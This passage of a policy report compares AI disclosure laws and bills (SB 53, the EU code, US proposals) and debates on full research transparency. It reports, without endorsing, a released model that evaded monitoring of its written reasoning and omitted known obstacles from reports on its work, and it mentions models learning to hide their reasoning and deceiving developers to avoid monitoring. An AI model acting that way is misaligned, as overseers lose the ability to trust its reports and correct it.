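Disclosure delays also matter more when progress is faster. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's models now improve as much in three months as they used to in six. A delay that would have been tolerable in 2024 may now leave outsiders a generation of models behind.

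### What the law requires

Secrecy breaks a rule only if somebody has a right to the information. In the United States that right is new and narrow.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers before release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of some serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | In use; voluntary, but linked to binding law | Risk assessment during development of models meant for the European market |
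| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill before Congress | Government approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally escapes their control. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of such risks, normally every three months. Companies only have to publish a report on a new model when they make the model available to others, so SB 53 would not have required Anthropic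 to tell the public about Mythos in February.

A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition covers little of what happened in 2026. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in at a health portal with minor effects would probably not qualify. An incident in which an agent deceives its developer to get around monitoring could qualify, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies may also remove trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

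The law bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers. Those recipients don't include private evaluators such as METR, so a researcher in Korbak's position could not rely on this protection for what he told METR.

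The European code, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to everyone who puts a large general-purpose model on the European market. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in training such a model, or of learning that it will. Companies that sign the code also assess risks throughout development and give the EU's AI Office a report by the time of release. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, compared with the three months that Australia waited. But under a recital in the Act, its duties should generally not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product. A company that kept its best research model to itself could therefore argue that the rules did not cover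 the model.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three American proposals, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of state law, according to Nathan Calvin, a critic whom thezvi quotes. Calvin also complains that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility.

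The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing hidden work, because evaluators inside a company could see a model before anyone decided whether to release it. The MONITOR Act would require approval at release, which does less about a model that is never released. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

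### Publishing all AI research

Some people think openness could make most research restrictions unnecessary. *AI 2040* proposes total research transparency, under which anyone could see what an AI researcher can see, including training code and experimental results, and run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

Planned Obsolescence bases its case for openness on experience of working with less access. With more openness, outside scientists would not have to guess in advance which facts mattered, and they could discuss what they found with anyone. Rules would also be easier to enforce. For example, many companies say they avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because a model might learn to hide what it is doing, but several have applied too much by accident. If the training code were open, researchers at rival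 companies could notice such a mistake at once, and they would have the expertise and motive to complain. Openness would also make it harder for a company to build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies rely on.

The blog acknowledges that this would almost wipe out the companies' valuable intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead over China. It predicts that the world will settle for a more limited approach based on outside auditors.

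In comments quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the METR redactions with a further objection, that explaining exactly what had sped up the company's research would give others a roadmap for going faster. A secret project would get the same roadmap. If the leading companies' private methods are a year ahead of published ones, and a year's progress cuts the necessary compute to a third, publishing everything would let a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s do the work of 30,000 without any chip smuggling. The gain would be smaller if some methods worked well only in very large training runs.

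Some hidden projects might get the methods even if they were kept secret. If states can steal trade secrets as easily as AI Frontiers claims, secrecy does little to hold back a government and mainly hinders small groups, universities and honest competitors. Small groups also have too few chips to make full use of a frontier method. But the objection that publishing methods helps secret projects is much stronger if research continues at full speed, because those projects would then receive every new advance. *AI 2040* tries to address this by holding back new algorithms while publishing existing ones. In that plan, total transparency therefore depends on restricting research. Total transparency also conflicts with MIRI's draft treaty, which would forbid the publication of dangerous methods.

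Companies could reveal much about danger without publishing their methods. METR publicly reported how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, even though Anthropic kept most of the reasons secret. A law could similarly require companies to disclose when they begin using a more capable model internally, how much research it does and what it has done without permission. Auditors could see the methods and report the risks to the public. This would help a secret project much less than publishing the methods would, though outsiders would have to trust the auditors.

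Even complete information doesn't stop a dangerous project unless somebody acts on it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reviews what OpenAI published about the model it released in November. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as having critical cyber abilities and, for the first time in a released model, a high ability to improve AI. In some tests it was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In August, Bilge had written that under OpenAI's own framework, the company was supposed to halt development if it built a model with critical cyber abilities. OpenAI went ahead with the release, saying it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

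The release may have been justified, but OpenAI made the decision, and no American statute required anyone else to approve it. Transparency has sometimes led companies to hold back. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. Both pauses were voluntary. Similarly, the six METR staff at Anthropic can warn the public that a training run is dangerous, but Anthropic decides whether to continue it.
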